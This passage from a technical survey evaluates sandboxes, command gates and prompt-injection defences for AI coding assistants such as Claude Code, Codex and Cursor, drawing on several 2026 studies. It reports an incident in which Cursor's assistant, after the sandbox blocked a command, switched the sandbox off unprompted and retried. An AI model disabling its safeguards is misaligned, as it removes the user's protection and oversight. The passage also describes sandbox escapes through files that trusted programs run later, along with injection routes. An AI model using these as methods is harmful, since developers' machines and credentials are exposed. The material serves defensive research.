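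- Landlock lets a process give up access to all files except those in listed folders.
- Seccomp filters the system calls themselves. Claude Code can use it to block Unix sockets, through which programs on the same machine communicate.

Claude Code uses bubblewrap and, optionally, seccomp. Cursor's *Run Modes* names Landlock and seccomp. For Codex, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* names bubblewrap and seccomp, while Li, who tested a later version, names bubblewrap and Landlock.

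The kernel also applies these limits to any process that a confined process starts, and neither process can remove them. Otherwise, a confined shell could get around the limits by starting an unconfined program. Of Li's 55 cases of harmful arguments, 18 involved an inspection program that started another program. Inside a sandbox, the second program may still start, but it can't write anywhere that the first one couldn't.

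Only processes that descend from the confined command inherit the sandbox's restrictions. The command can still send a request to a program that was already running outside the sandbox, and that program acts with its own privileges. To prevent this, the sandbox has to block the connection between the two.

### What three products confine by default

The table summarises vendor documentation from May to October 2026. The entry on when Cursor uses its sandbox comes from a copy of Cursor's documentation published by Tech Dev Notes (2026).

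| | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the sandbox applies | Only if the user turns it on | By default | In Auto-review mode, to shell commands that can run in it and are not on the allowlist |
| Where commands can write | Working folder, a temporary folder, folders the user adds | Workspace and temporary folders | Workspace and temporary folders |
| What commands can read | Nearly the whole computer | No general limit stated; profiles can deny chosen paths | The whole file system |
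| Network | No destination until someone approves it | Off | Blocked |
| Write-protected inside the project | Assistant and editor settings, MCP configuration, Git hooks and settings | `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` | Settings of Cursor, Claude Code and VS Code, among others |

According to Anthropic, Claude Code by default runs commands without the sandbox if a required package such as bubblewrap is missing. This is the opposite of a fail-safe default, although a setting can make the program exit instead. On Windows, Claude Code's sandbox works only inside WSL2, a Linux environment, whereas Codex also has a native Windows sandbox.

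Codex makes the whole `.git` folder read-only for sandboxed commands, so an ordinary commit presumably has to run outside the sandbox. Commits still work inside Claude Code's sandbox.

The defaults limit writing more than reading. In Claude Code or Cursor, a sandboxed command can read private keys unless the user has denied access to them, and only the network limit then stops it from sending them out. In Claude Code, the command can connect to the network only through a proxy, a relay program outside the sandbox that checks the requested host name against a list of allowed domains, which starts empty. The proxy checks the name before looking it up, which should also stop the leak in CVE-2025-55284, where the lookup carried a secret to the attacker.

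A sandbox also reduces the number of approval prompts. In Claude Code's auto-allow mode, most sandboxed commands run without a prompt because the kernel limits what they can do. Deny rules still apply, and certain deletions still go through the normal approval process.

### Codex's sandbox with and without an allow rule

Li's tests of Codex provide the strongest measurement of such a sandbox. Li ran the 55 harmful-argument cases inside Codex's read-only sandbox, without any allow rules. None made a lasting change to a file, although Codex's command gate had approved 39 of them. Another 28 cases, designed to alter the project itself, eight through Git's metadata and 20 through ordinary files, also changed nothing.

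Li monitored lasting changes in the project and in selected places outside it. These sandbox tests did not count programs that started or files that a command only read, and they covered only Linux. They are good evidence that the sandbox stops unwanted writes, even when the gate has misclassified the command.

Codex can lose this protection when the user adds an allow rule. If every command in a line matches such a rule, Codex runs the line outside the sandbox, even though the user has selected read-only mode. The number of harmful cases that take effect then rises:

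| Test set | Read-only sandbox alone | Read-only mode with matching allow rules |
|---|---|---|
| 55 harmful-argument cases | 0 | 39 |
| 28 workspace cases | 0 | 15 |
| 33 attacks from published advisories | 0 | 7 |

Li derived the figures in the right-hand column by combining the gate's verdicts with the effects that the same lines have in Bash without a sandbox, and did not run every case through the complete product. But ten live runs, five with each of two models, confirmed the mechanism. In all ten, the prohibited effect occurred and the sandbox program never started.

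Li calls this a policy–sandbox inversion. A user might choose read-only mode for safety and then, to avoid needless prompts, allow a few inspection programs. Allowing those programs lets them run outside the sandbox, even though some of them can write files or start other programs.

OpenAI had already documented this behaviour in March 2026, when it defined an "allow" rule as "Run the command outside the sandbox without prompting". Users need a way to exempt tools that can't work inside the sandbox. But Li considers the behaviour a defect because it contradicts the mode the user selected, and that view is more convincing for users who only wanted to skip a prompt. Codex decides whether to prompt the user and whether to sandbox the command together. It should decide them separately, so that approving a command never loosens its restrictions.

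Li reported the problem to OpenAI on 22 November 2026, after testing version 0.171.0. The preprint mentions no patch and still withholds the code details. OpenAI documents the behaviour, so may not regard it as a fault. The inversion is striking because Barbaste and colleagues cite Codex's combination of rules, model reviewer and sandbox as the most elaborate safety layer among eleven products.

In other products too, approving a command can let it run outside the sandbox. According to Cursor's May 2026 documentation, allowlisted commands "skip sandbox restrictions and run immediately". Claude Code first runs an allowed command inside the sandbox. If the command fails there, the model can request a retry outside it, and Anthropic states that a matching allow rule also approves the retry. Users can turn off these retries or add a rule that requires confirmation before each one.

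A model may try to leave the sandbox without any instruction to do so. Help Net Security describes a test by the company Forever Security in which a web page led Cursor's assistant to propose a harmful command, and the user approved it with one keypress. When the sandbox blocked the command, the assistant switched the sandbox off and tried again, though nothing on the page had told it to. The attack didn't work every time, because it depended on the model's behaviour. Cursor fixed the flaw on 1 October 2026, three weeks after the report.

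### Processes that never enter the sandbox

Claude Code's sandbox applies to shell commands and the processes they start. It doesn't cover the built-in tools for reading and editing files, which follow permission rules instead. It also doesn't cover MCP servers, hooks, language servers or helper programs such as the one that supplies an API key. These programs run with the user's full access, so a hook can read a file that the sandbox hides from shell commands.

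Users can also let some shell commands run outside Claude Code's sandbox by listing them as exceptions. Docker, a program that runs software in containers, and most database clients don't work inside it. Claude Code recognises exceptions by comparing text, so the boundary for these commands again depends on a pattern. The matching is cautious, since every command in a line must match, and a line with a redirection or a nested command stays inside the sandbox. But if an exception covers a script in the project, the model can edit the script and then run it with full access.

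Start-up code can also escape the sandbox. Li found that when Codex checked the repository's status with Git, before the model had done anything, the check could run a program named in the project's own Git settings. The program ran outside the sandbox, even though the user had not trusted the folder and had selected read-only mode. Codex had some protection against Git hooks, but not against this setting. Li reported the flaw together with the inversion and is withholding the details. The cause resembles that of the Git flaws in Claude Code's start-up phase, and a command gate can't help because no command passes through it.

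Running the whole assistant inside a container, a virtual machine or a separate sandbox puts its file tools, hooks and MCP servers behind the same boundary. Anthropic describes several such arrangements for Claude Code. The assistant can still reach anything inside the boundary, including the project and any credentials it needs.

### Fifteen routes to a protected file

To see how the layers fit together, Roy (2026), in *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not*, lists fifteen ways an assistant could get the contents of a protected file. Roy uses an assistant, apparently Claude Code, to work on a program that simulates fluid flow. Some of its source files contain unpublished or licensed models. The compiler has to read those files to build the program, but their contents must not reach the language model, because they would then leave the machine.

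The September 2026 study compares Claude Code's permission rules and its sandbox as Roy had set them up:

| Layer that refuses the read | Number of routes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 2 | Printing the file with an ordinary command |
| Sandbox only | 7 | Reading through an interpreter, a link or a shell redirection |
| Permission rules only | 1 | The assistant's built-in file-reading tool |
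| Neither | 5 | A hook, an MCP server, a build recipe, the project's Git history, a compiler option that prints source code |

The container in which the assistant ran covered none of the fifteen, because the protected files were part of the project inside it.

The seven routes in the second row show what a sandbox adds to a deny list. Roy had extended the list over five weeks, from 14 rules to 586. Although the four revisions added fewer and fewer new command names (118, 13, 4 and 0), the last still had to add 30 rules, because fifteen commands already on the list were blocked for a protected folder but not for a single protected file. All seven routes still got past the list, and a path limit in the operating system covered them without naming any command.

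The evidence for the table is limited. Roy tested two routes on decoy files and saw both refused, but did not try the other thirteen. The remaining classifications come from the vendor's documentation, the rules and reasoning about how the shell works, and no second person checked them. The classifications describe one configuration and don't measure how often attacks would succeed.

The assistant's shell starts the compiler, so the compiler inherits the shell's limits. If those limits hide the protected files, the build fails. If Roy exempts the compiler, the assistant can use it to print a protected file instead of compiling it. The sandbox can't prevent this because it controls which paths a process can open, not who receives the contents.

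An administrator could use a kernel policy that gives the compiler different rights from the program that started it. For users without administrator rights, Roy suggests a broker, a separate user account that owns the files and runs builds on request. The assistant can choose which version of its own code to build but can't change the build recipe. This only approximates the rule, because compiler errors quote the lines that caused them. If the broker removes those lines, the assistant can't use them to correct its edits.

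### Files that trusted programs run later

A sandboxed command can do harm by writing a file that another program later executes. In July 2026, three researchers at Pillar Security, Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, published seven findings on Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Google's Antigravity:

| Product | What got past the boundary | Status in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
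| Cursor | A Python interpreter in the project, which the editor's Python extension ran | Fixed |
| Cursor | Git settings in a folder not called `.git`, which the Git extension acted on | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | A project file that defines hooks in Claude Code's format | Fixed in version 3.0.0 (CVE-2026-48124) |
| Antigravity | A task file in the project, which the editor later ran | Accepted, with a lower rating |
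| Antigravity | System features that its macOS profile had not blocked | Accepted, with a lower rating |
| Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI | Docker's background service | Fixed |
| Codex CLI | An allowlisted Git command with harmful arguments | Fixed in version 0.95.0 |

In the first four cases, the sandbox worked as intended when the assistant wrote the file. The Python extension, for example, runs the interpreters it finds in a project to identify their versions. If the assistant has replaced one, the extension runs the replacement outside the sandbox with the developer's full privileges. The user doesn't have to approve this and may not notice it.

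Docker's background service doesn't inherit the sandbox's restrictions because it was running before the assistant started. It can create containers with access to the whole disk, so a confined command that can reach its socket can use it to get access that the kernel would deny the command itself. The sandbox therefore has to block access to the socket.

Antigravity's macOS sandbox profile allowed every operation except those on a denylist. The list omitted some system features that could start an unconfined program. A profile that denied operations by default would have blocked those features.

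Cohen and colleagues say that in "almost every case" the assistant only had to write something that trusted software outside the sandbox would later use. This clearly describes four of the seven findings they list; the other three concern a background service, a permissive profile and the side effects of an allowlisted program. Pillar also sells a product that monitors what happens when trusted software uses files an assistant has written. The vendors' responses nevertheless support the findings. Google rated its two flaws lower because it considered them hard to exploit, and The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports no fix for either.

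Vendors can fix this by protecting the files, which is easier, or by confining the programs that read them. By August 2026, Cursor blocked writes to the settings folders of VS Code and Claude Code. Claude Code's sandbox also blocks files that would turn the working folder into a bare Git repository. Users cannot exempt a single path from the sandbox's protection with a permission rule, but they can turn off file isolation altogether.

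A list of protected files has the same weakness as other denylists, because whoever writes it must know every file that some trusted program will execute. It also can't include build files and test scripts, which the assistant often has to edit. Cohen and colleagues recommend running helper programs under the same limits as the assistant's own commands where possible. The Python extension could then start the altered interpreter without giving it any new access. This would be harder to arrange, since many extensions come from other companies and are designed to use the whole machine.

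### A folder limit that covered only part of a browser

Several assistants now include a browser for previewing the pages they build. A sandbox for shell commands doesn't limit this browser, so the browser needs its own restrictions. In October 2026, Forever Security disclosed flaws in the browsers of Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop.

VS Code and Claude Desktop let a local page read only files in its project folder but, according to Help Net Security, did not apply this limit to other code that the page could start. That code could read files anywhere on the disk. Codex's browser had no folder limit at all. The attack required the user to click a link that the assistant offered while setting up a malicious project. In the researchers' test, that single click let the attack collect login keys and access tokens and send them out.

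Codex and VS Code still had no fix on 29 October 2026. Microsoft declined the report, saying the user had already trusted the folder, and OpenAI had not replied. Anthropic also declined Forever's report but accepted one that another company, Noma Security, filed a day later. Cursor and GitHub had fixed their flaws by 29 October. GitHub's flaw let a page in the Copilot browser display a false address above a fake login form.

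The failure in VS Code and Claude Desktop violates the principle of complete mediation, because two parts of the same browser had different access to the same files. The limit should apply whenever any part of the browser opens a file.

Lists of files that an assistant should ignore have a similar gap. GitHub's content exclusion keeps named files out of Copilot's chat and completions, but Roy quotes GitHub as saying that it doesn't work in Copilot CLI or in agent mode. Cursor warns that its ignore file can't stop terminal commands or MCP tools from reading the files it lists.

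### What a correct sandbox permits

A coding assistant has to edit project files to be useful, so a sandbox that allows ordinary work also allows damage to those files. In Li's tests of Codex's workspace mode, the sandbox protected all eight Git metadata targets, and none of 968 attack templates changed a monitored file outside the project. The sandbox permitted all 20 writes to ordinary project files, as designed.

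Codex also uses a classifier to pick out dangerous commands, and its rating determines whether the user has a chance to stop such a write. The classifier rated 27 of the 28 workspace cases as safe, including one that deleted a folder and everything in it. Li counts this as a separate defect. In all eight live trials of destructive or otherwise harmful project operations, the command took effect while the sandbox was running. Because `.git` is read-only, a developer can restore any file they had committed but loses uncommitted work.

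The sandbox also does not limit harmful calls planted in source code when the developer later runs the program in their own terminal, which is not sandboxed.

A command can also leak data through any destination it is allowed to reach. Anthropic gives the example of `github.com`, which many projects need. The sandbox proxy can identify the site but not the account that receives the data, so a hijacked command could upload a secret to an attacker's repository. By default, the proxy doesn't inspect encrypted traffic and relies on the host name that the command supplies. Anthropic warns that a program may therefore be able to give an allowed name and reach a different server.

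The user's settings can allow wider network access. In Claude Code's mode that skips permission checks, commands can contact hosts outside the allowlist unless the user or an administrator has locked the list. In Codex, turning on network access for commands lets them connect to any destination unless the user also turns on a separate feature that limits destinations. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a stricter policy for the company's own staff, which allows expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar domains.

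File and network limits also depend on each other. A command with open network access can send out any key it can read. Even with network limits, a command that can write anywhere can change a program that later runs outside the sandbox, where those limits don't apply. Anthropic therefore says a sandbox needs both kinds of isolation.

To reduce the damage from a leaked credential, the user can tell Claude Code to give commands a placeholder instead of the real secret, and can name the hosts that should receive the real value. The proxy replaces the placeholder only in requests to those hosts, so an upload to any other allowed host contains a useless string. If the user names no hosts, the proxy replaces the placeholder in requests to every allowed domain, and an upload to any of them can carry the real secret. Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials, so the placeholder protects only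 those the user has listed. On macOS it doesn't work for credential files, which the sandbox blocks instead. A hijacked command can also misuse a secret without knowing it. If the real token gives permission to delete a repository, a request with the placeholder can delete it too.

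## Can the check and the execution be made one step?

A sandbox limits what a misread command can do, but the gate and the shell still interpret the command separately. A harness can avoid this by translating each request once, into a structured plan that lists the programs to start, their arguments and the files to open. It checks the plan and then carries it out itself, without passing any text to a shell. If the translation is wrong, the result may differ from what was intended, but the gate will still have checked what runs.

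Li, whose ParseGap tests compared eight products' gates with Bash, built a gate called ShellPlan on this principle. ShellPlan supports only part of Bash's grammar and escalates everything else.

### One command through ShellPlan

Suppose Ana's assistant proposes a line that shows the state of the repository and, if that works, merges some notes into one sorted file:

`git status && sort notes/*.txt > all-notes.txt`

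Assume that `notes` contains `april.txt` and `may.txt`, and that Ana's policy allows both programs and lets commands write inside the workspace. ShellPlan handles the line in six steps:

1. Compilation. ShellPlan parses the line into a plan in which `sort` runs only if `git status` succeeds. Each command in the plan has the form ⟨*A*, *w*₀ *w*₁ … *w*ₙ, *R*⟩, where *A* holds any variables set on the same line, *w*₀ is the program, the other words are its arguments and *R* lists the redirections. For `sort`, *A* is empty, the only argument is the pattern `notes/*.txt`, and *R* contains the output file. The program's name has to appear literally in the line, so a variable can't supply it.
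2. Argument rules. For each program it knows, ShellPlan has a list of permitted options and a limit on the number of file names. `sort` may read files, but it may not use the options that name an output file or a helper program.
3. Repository settings. Before starting Git, ShellPlan uses fixed, read-only Git commands to list the settings of the repository and of any repositories nested inside it. Every setting must be on an allowlist, which leaves out filters, file monitors and other settings that can start programs.
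4. Expansion. ShellPlan replaces the pattern with `notes/april.txt` and `notes/may.txt`, then applies the argument rules again to the finished list. A file whose name looks like an option therefore can't add a forbidden one. ShellPlan also checks that the `sort` program is outside the workspace, so the project can't substitute its own.
5. File opening. ShellPlan opens `all-notes.txt` by much the same handle method as described earlier for file edits, and also refuses Git metadata.
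6. Direct execution. ShellPlan passes the program and the list of arguments to the operating system through a system call, `execve`. The arguments are already separate items, so a space or a semicolon in a file name has no special meaning.

ShellPlan checks the whole plan before it starts anything, then repeats the checks that depend on the machine's state before each command. If `all-notes.txt` is unsafe to open when ShellPlan reaches `sort`, `git status` has already run but `sort` never starts.

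ShellPlan also escalates a pipeline in which one command writes a file while Git is running, because that command could change Git's settings after the third step. Even a project with good reasons to use filters or similar settings loses automatic approval for its Git commands.

### What the two theorems guarantee

Li proves two statements about a formal model of ShellPlan. The preprint contains only sketches of the proofs, and Li promises to release the complete versions with the software after the embargo on the vendors' flaws ends.

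Under the theorem on single interpretation, only what ShellPlan has authorised can start. If a line doesn't compile or its plan fails the policy, none of its commands run and none of its output files open. If the plan passes, every process that ShellPlan starts directly is either a command in the plan or one of the fixed read-only checks, and no part of the original text reaches a shell. This holds for any program, but the theorem doesn't cover what the program does after it starts.

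The theorem on effect containment limits what happens next if every command in the plan uses one of the 20 core utilities for which ShellPlan has argument rules. These are mostly inspection programs such as `cat`, `grep` and `sort`, plus `find` and six read-only uses of Git. Such a plan writes only to authorised output files, temporary files created by `sort`, and Git's own index, which `git status` refreshes. It starts no other program unless trusted settings outside the workspace name that program.

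This theorem assumes Li's threat model, in which programs, settings and environment variables from outside the workspace are trustworthy. It also assumes that each utility behaves as its rules describe.

Some of the command is therefore still interpreted twice. `sort` parses its own arguments, and ShellPlan's rules have to parse them in the same way. When Li compared the rules with the real programs, the first round of testing found nine options where they disagreed on whether the next word belonged to the option. The final round found no disagreements across 1,213 options. Li also tried all 85 Git settings on the allowlist, and none made Git start an unexpected program. These are good tests of particular versions, but they aren't a proof, and a later version could behave differently.

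Neither theorem limits what an approved command can read. An attacker who steers the model can still use `cat` to print a private key into the conversation. Li excludes this case from the study.

### Why test runners fall outside the second guarantee

When a developer allows `npm test`, ShellPlan starts `npm` with exactly the approved arguments, as the first theorem guarantees. `npm` then looks up the test script in the project's files and runs it, normally in a shell. Similarly, the Python test runner pytest loads code from the project, and `make` runs the commands in the project's build file. Under Li's assumptions, the attacker may have written all of these files.

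Argument rules can't limit a program's effects when the harmful instructions are in the files rather than in the command, because the rules would have to predict what an arbitrary program will do. ShellPlan leaves such programs to the developer's own policy and marks them as outside its specifications.

When Li replayed recorded coding sessions with pytest allowed, 44 of the 398 commands that ShellPlan admitted had effects outside the policy, and all 44 were pytest runs. The count for Codex CLI was 46 of 390, so most of ShellPlan's advantage disappeared. Nobody was attacking these sessions, and the effects were probably by-products such as cache files. But running tests is a large part of what a coding assistant does, so developers need some other limit on the test process.

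### Security and cost together

Under read-only policies, ShellPlan admitted none of 4,174 attack cases. The cases are less varied than that total suggests, since 2,685 are automatically generated mutations and Li did not remove duplicates across sets. A gate that refused everything would also admit no attacks, but ShellPlan escalated only 12 of 161 harmless read-only commands (7.5 per cent), less than half the rate of Mistral Vibe or Codex CLI. It approved none of 316 commands that were not read-only.

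The trials with ten models, where nobody was available to approve escalated commands, give a better idea of the cost.

| Outcome | No gate | ShellPlan |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded (of 90) | 62 | 0 |
| Harmless tasks completed, all models (of 100) | 93 | 74 |
| Standard tasks, six frontier models (of 36) | 36 | 36 |
| Tasks with unsupported syntax, six frontier models (of 24) | 24 | 20 |
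| Standard tasks, four smaller models (of 24) | 17 | 13 |
| Tasks with unsupported syntax, four smaller models (of 16) | 16 | 5 |

None of the 90 runs succeeded, but a true success rate of up to about 4 per cent is still plausible. A separate set of 250 attack runs also produced no successes, which lowers that limit to 1.5 per cent.

How much ShellPlan disrupts harmless work depends mainly on how well a model recovers from a refusal. ShellPlan escalated something in 54 of the 100 harmless runs, and the models still finished 36 of those 54, mostly by rewriting the command. The frontier models failed only four tasks, all deliberately written to request syntax that ShellPlan doesn't support. With a user present, many of the failed tasks would probably have led to an approval prompt instead, which brings the problems of human review.

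Li also replayed sessions in which other assistants had fixed real bugs, and wrote down the hypotheses and scoring before running anything. In 48 sessions from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bug reports from open-source projects, ShellPlan admitted 343 of 456 read-only steps (75 per cent), and Codex CLI's gate admitted 73 per cent. In 12 sessions by the assistant OpenHands, ShellPlan admitted none of 108.

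OpenHands had started every command with `cd` to enter the project folder, and ShellPlan doesn't support `cd`. Together, `cd` and `nl`, which numbers lines, caused 198 of the 221 escalations across both sets. Li considers both easy to add. That seems right for `nl`, but `cd` changes the folder from which ShellPlan has to resolve every later path, so a mistake in handling it could affect the path checks too.

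### Faults in ShellPlan itself

Li designed the gate, most of the tests and the policy that defines a violation. The recorded sessions came from elsewhere, which makes the evaluation somewhat more independent, but no outside group has yet attacked ShellPlan and published the results.

Li audited ShellPlan twice. The first audit found 15 faults, eight of which affected security, and the second found 18 in the revised version, six of which affected security. In the earlier versions, hard links could lead outside the workspace, somebody could replace a folder with a link after ShellPlan had authorised a write, and Git could start a filter program. The vendors' products have had similar problems. Compiling the command only once avoids a mismatch between the check and the shell's interpretation, but ShellPlan still needs correct code for paths and Git.

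All 21 new attacks on the final version of ShellPlan failed under the read-only and standard policies. The one remaining fault appeared when the policy allowed writing. ShellPlan could fail to recognise a specially prepared folder as Git metadata and let commands change files inside it. In a follow-up test of 52 commands, ordinary Bash ran hooks from such a folder 20 times, while ShellPlan never did because its other Git checks stopped the commands.

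Another test repeatedly replaced a folder with a link while ShellPlan attempted 1,000 writes. None landed outside the workspace, but 741 ended in errors that ShellPlan did not handle. These crashes were safe but would annoy users.

A single interpretation can also be wrong. ShellPlan admitted 434 commands from a public collection, and for one of them it printed different output from Bash because a nested command didn't receive its input. Nothing dangerous happened, but an assistant that relies on the output could draw a false conclusion.

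### Typed tools in place of shell commands

The harness can also avoid parsing command lines by giving the model typed tools instead, each of which accepts a few fields with fixed meanings. Rather than writing a `grep` command, the model might fill in the text to search for and the folder to search in, and the harness would run the search. Assistants' built-in tools for reading and editing files already work this way.

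This removes every failure that comes from quotation marks, variables or separators. It also removes harmful options, as long as the tool has no field for them. The path check is as hard as before, because a folder name can still lead through a link. A tool called "run tests" still executes the project's code, however few fields it has, and the editing tool can still insert harmful calls into source files.

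Jing (2026), in *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know*, studies a gate that checks structured actions, each made up of a verb, the objects it affects and the zones of the disk where those objects really are. A request can arrive in this form, or a separate component can translate a shell script into it. Jing ran 65 scripts on Linux, 57 of which the policy forbade. Of the forbidden scripts, 25 had their effect without the gate and none did with it. All eight harmless scripts still ran with the gate on. AppArmor, a Linux mechanism that limits programs by file path, allowed 8 of the 25 effects, because permission to write in a folder includes permission to destroy what is there.

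The result supports judging actions by their real targets, but it is weak evidence for typed tools because the 65 scripts were shell text. Jing's translator interpreted them for the gate, and Bash then interpreted them again. Jing also tested his own system as sole author. His gate can't check effects outside the file system, such as network connections.

Two of Jing's bugs show how structured actions can fail. In one, a script with a syntax error made the translator produce an action with no target, so the gate did not block it. The repaired version refuses such scripts. In the other, two components that produced actions used the same field with different meanings, so the same request got opposite verdicts depending on which component handled it. A structured format prevents differences in how quotation marks are interpreted, but the components that write and read it must still give each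 field the same meaning.

The greater drawback is limited coverage, because somebody has to write a tool for everything a developer might ask the assistant to do. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) describes a related difficulty with Baya, an assistant for websites. In an early version, the model produced a plan listing operations, their order and their dependencies, and a fixed engine carried it out. Real tasks needed more flexible processing of the results than the engine allowed. Baya completed substantially more of them once the model wrote Python programs instead. Software projects are at least as varied as websites, so narrow tools alone would probably leave an assistant unable to do much of its work.

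### Separating instructions from data

ShellPlan and typed tools control how an action runs, but an attacker's text can still influence which action the model chooses. Debenedetti and colleagues addressed this in 2025 with CaMeL, a design that keeps untrusted text away from the model that makes the plan. *CaMeLoT* (2026), an extension, explains how it works.

Suppose Ana asks an assistant to email the test results to the address in the project's contact file. A planning model receives only her request and writes a short program, in a restricted form of Python, that reads the file, extracts the address, runs the tests and sends the results. An interpreter runs the program. To extract the address, it passes the file to a second, quarantined model, which can return a value but can't use tools. A hidden instruction in the contact file therefore can't add a step to the program.

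Text in an untrusted file can still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, so the interpreter tags each value with its source and with the people allowed to read it. Before every tool call, it runs a policy that checks these tags and can block an address that came from an untrusted file. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that a sandbox that permits email lacks this information.

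The protection covers only what the policy specifies. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) analyses an example policy that requires the subject and body of an email to be trusted, but not the recipient. It proves that no change to the untrusted text can affect the subject or body of a message that passes, but the recipient has no such protection.

Untrusted data can also determine which of the plan's existing branches runs. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls this branch steering and does not count it as a breach of its guarantee. The harm depends on what the branches do. In *L3M* (2026), a quarantined model reads a public bug report and may answer only "yes", "no" or "unclear" when asked whether the parser has a regression. An attacker who takes over that model can choose only which of these answers it gives. If "yes" leads to a person looking at the parser, the harm is small, but it would be larger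 if "yes" automatically undid the last change.

CaMeL doesn't repair a faulty command parser or path check. If the plan includes running the project's tests, the attacker's test code still runs.

Planning everything in advance also suits some tasks much better than others. Maloyan and Namiot report that CaMeL solved 77 per cent of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of office-like jobs, with provable security. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower figure for a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which completed 30.9 per cent of the tasks with CaMeL and 61.9 per cent without a defence. That test allowed three planning attempts instead of ten, but the original figure for that model was only about 35 per cent.

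Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) report in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks need a plan that changes along the way. They built 60 tasks that all need one, and CaMeL completed none of them with any of the four models in the main results. They attribute this to CaMeL's fixed plans. Missing policies may also have contributed, since *AutoDojo* (2026) notes that CaMeL needs extensive policies written for each set of tasks.

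Debugging is a task of this kind, because the next step depends on an error message that the planner isn't allowed to see. A planner can try to cover every outcome in advance, but the plans become large. When *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted CaMeL to operating a desktop computer, the average plan contained about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five tool calls and four branches on AgentDojo.

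*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes TACIT, a system that lets the model write complete programs in Scala, whereas CaMeL's form of Python doesn't let a plan define its own functions. Before a program runs, the compiler checks that code working on secret data can't print it, write it to a file or send it over the network. The model can process data in more ways than in CaMeL, but the planner still can't see an error message safely.

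Hu and colleagues tried to solve that problem with two models that work side by side. The exploring model reads the untrusted bug report but can't act. The safe model edits the project and runs commands, and receives only hints of up to 100 characters from the other. Hu and colleagues assume that an attack on a strong model needs more text than that, and a detector also screens each hint. On 232 tasks from SWE-bench with planted instructions, the results were as follows:

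| Design | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| One undefended model | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| Strict separation, no hints | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Twin Agent, short hints | 62.5% | 0.0% |
| Twin Agent, attack designed against it | 62.5% | 4.7% |

With the short hints, the assistant regained all the usefulness it had lost under strict separation, but it cost roughly twice as much to run as the undefended assistant. The hints also let some attacks back in, and Hu and colleagues claim no formal guarantee.

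The experiment has a larger gap for coding assistants, because it treated only the bug report as untrusted. The safe model read the repository and the output of its commands directly, so an instruction hidden in a README or a rule file would have reached it without passing through the hints. An assistant that opened a stranger's project would have to treat those files as untrusted too. Nearly everything would then have to pass through 100-character hints, and these results don't show whether debugging would still work.

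### Does architecture beat later checks?

Maloyan and Namiot conclude that prompt injection needs architectural remedies instead of improvised filters. Liu and colleagues likewise consider filters fragile as long as instructions and untrusted text reach the model in one stream. The detectors that failed against adapted attacks support this view. AgentDyn gives a more mixed picture. With GPT-4o, an older model, and planted instructions in every run, the defences performed like this:

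| Defence | How it works | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| PromptGuard2 | Filters tool results | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| ProtectAI | Filters tool results | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| CaMeL | Fixed plan and data tags | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DRIFT | Initial plan that a validator can extend | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| Meta SecAlign (a different model) | Training to ignore injected instructions | 53.4% | 9.0% |

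The filters either missed most attacks or blocked nearly all useful work, partly because they couldn't distinguish helpful instructions on a web page from malicious ones. DRIFT, which builds its limits into the way the assistant works, did better than both filters. But CaMeL preserved no more useful work than the worst filter, and the defence that preserved the most was better training, which is neither an architecture nor a later check. The attacks were simple, so the table is better evidence of how much useful work each design loses than of how well it would resist a determined attacker.

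ShellPlan's large advantage over Roo Code's rules appeared in the trials with attacks. In the recorded SWE-bench sessions, which had no attacks, the only commands ShellPlan admitted that broke the read-only policy were five that refreshed Git's index. Codex CLI, Roo Code and Gemini CLI each admitted four others out of about 350. All four commands used the same option for editing files in place, and a single deny rule stopped them. For an honest model doing ordinary work, a conventional gate with that rule added was therefore about as good as ShellPlan.

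Interpreting the command once accounts for only part of that advantage, since the early prototype, which had no argument rules, still admitted more than half of the harmful-argument cases. The rest came from lists of permitted arguments, which a vendor could add to an existing gate without replacing the shell. Testing ShellPlan's argument rules in front of ordinary Bash would show how much the single interpretation contributes. Single interpretation should matter most for undiscovered parsing faults, because no rule can exist for them yet.

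ShellPlan also tends to fail more visibly than a pattern-matching gate. It escalates constructs it doesn't support, so the user notices and can report them, whereas the gate may approve constructs it doesn't recognise without anyone noticing. This advantage comes from refusing by default, which a conventional gate can also do, as Continue's does. Built-in defences can fail silently too, as ShellPlan's 14 security faults and the sandbox escapes in Cursor and Antigravity did until somebody looked for them.

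Later checks are quicker to introduce. A team can add a deny rule the day it learns of a flaw, and a model judge works with existing shells and scripts. In Li's trials, the judge missed a few attacks, but 13 more of the 100 harmless tasks succeeded with it than with ShellPlan. A team that finds the built-in design too restrictive may switch it off and lose all the protection it provides.

A built-in design can sometimes be added without waiting for the vendor. Li connected ShellPlan to an unmodified copy of Codex CLI as an MCP server, and all five read-only attacks that had worked against the standard product failed. But Li had to turn off Codex's own shell, hooks, plugins and helper agents so that every command went through ShellPlan. The commands also ran outside Codex's sandbox, under a separate account with few privileges, so Codex's file and network limits would no longer contain the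 damage from a fault in ShellPlan.
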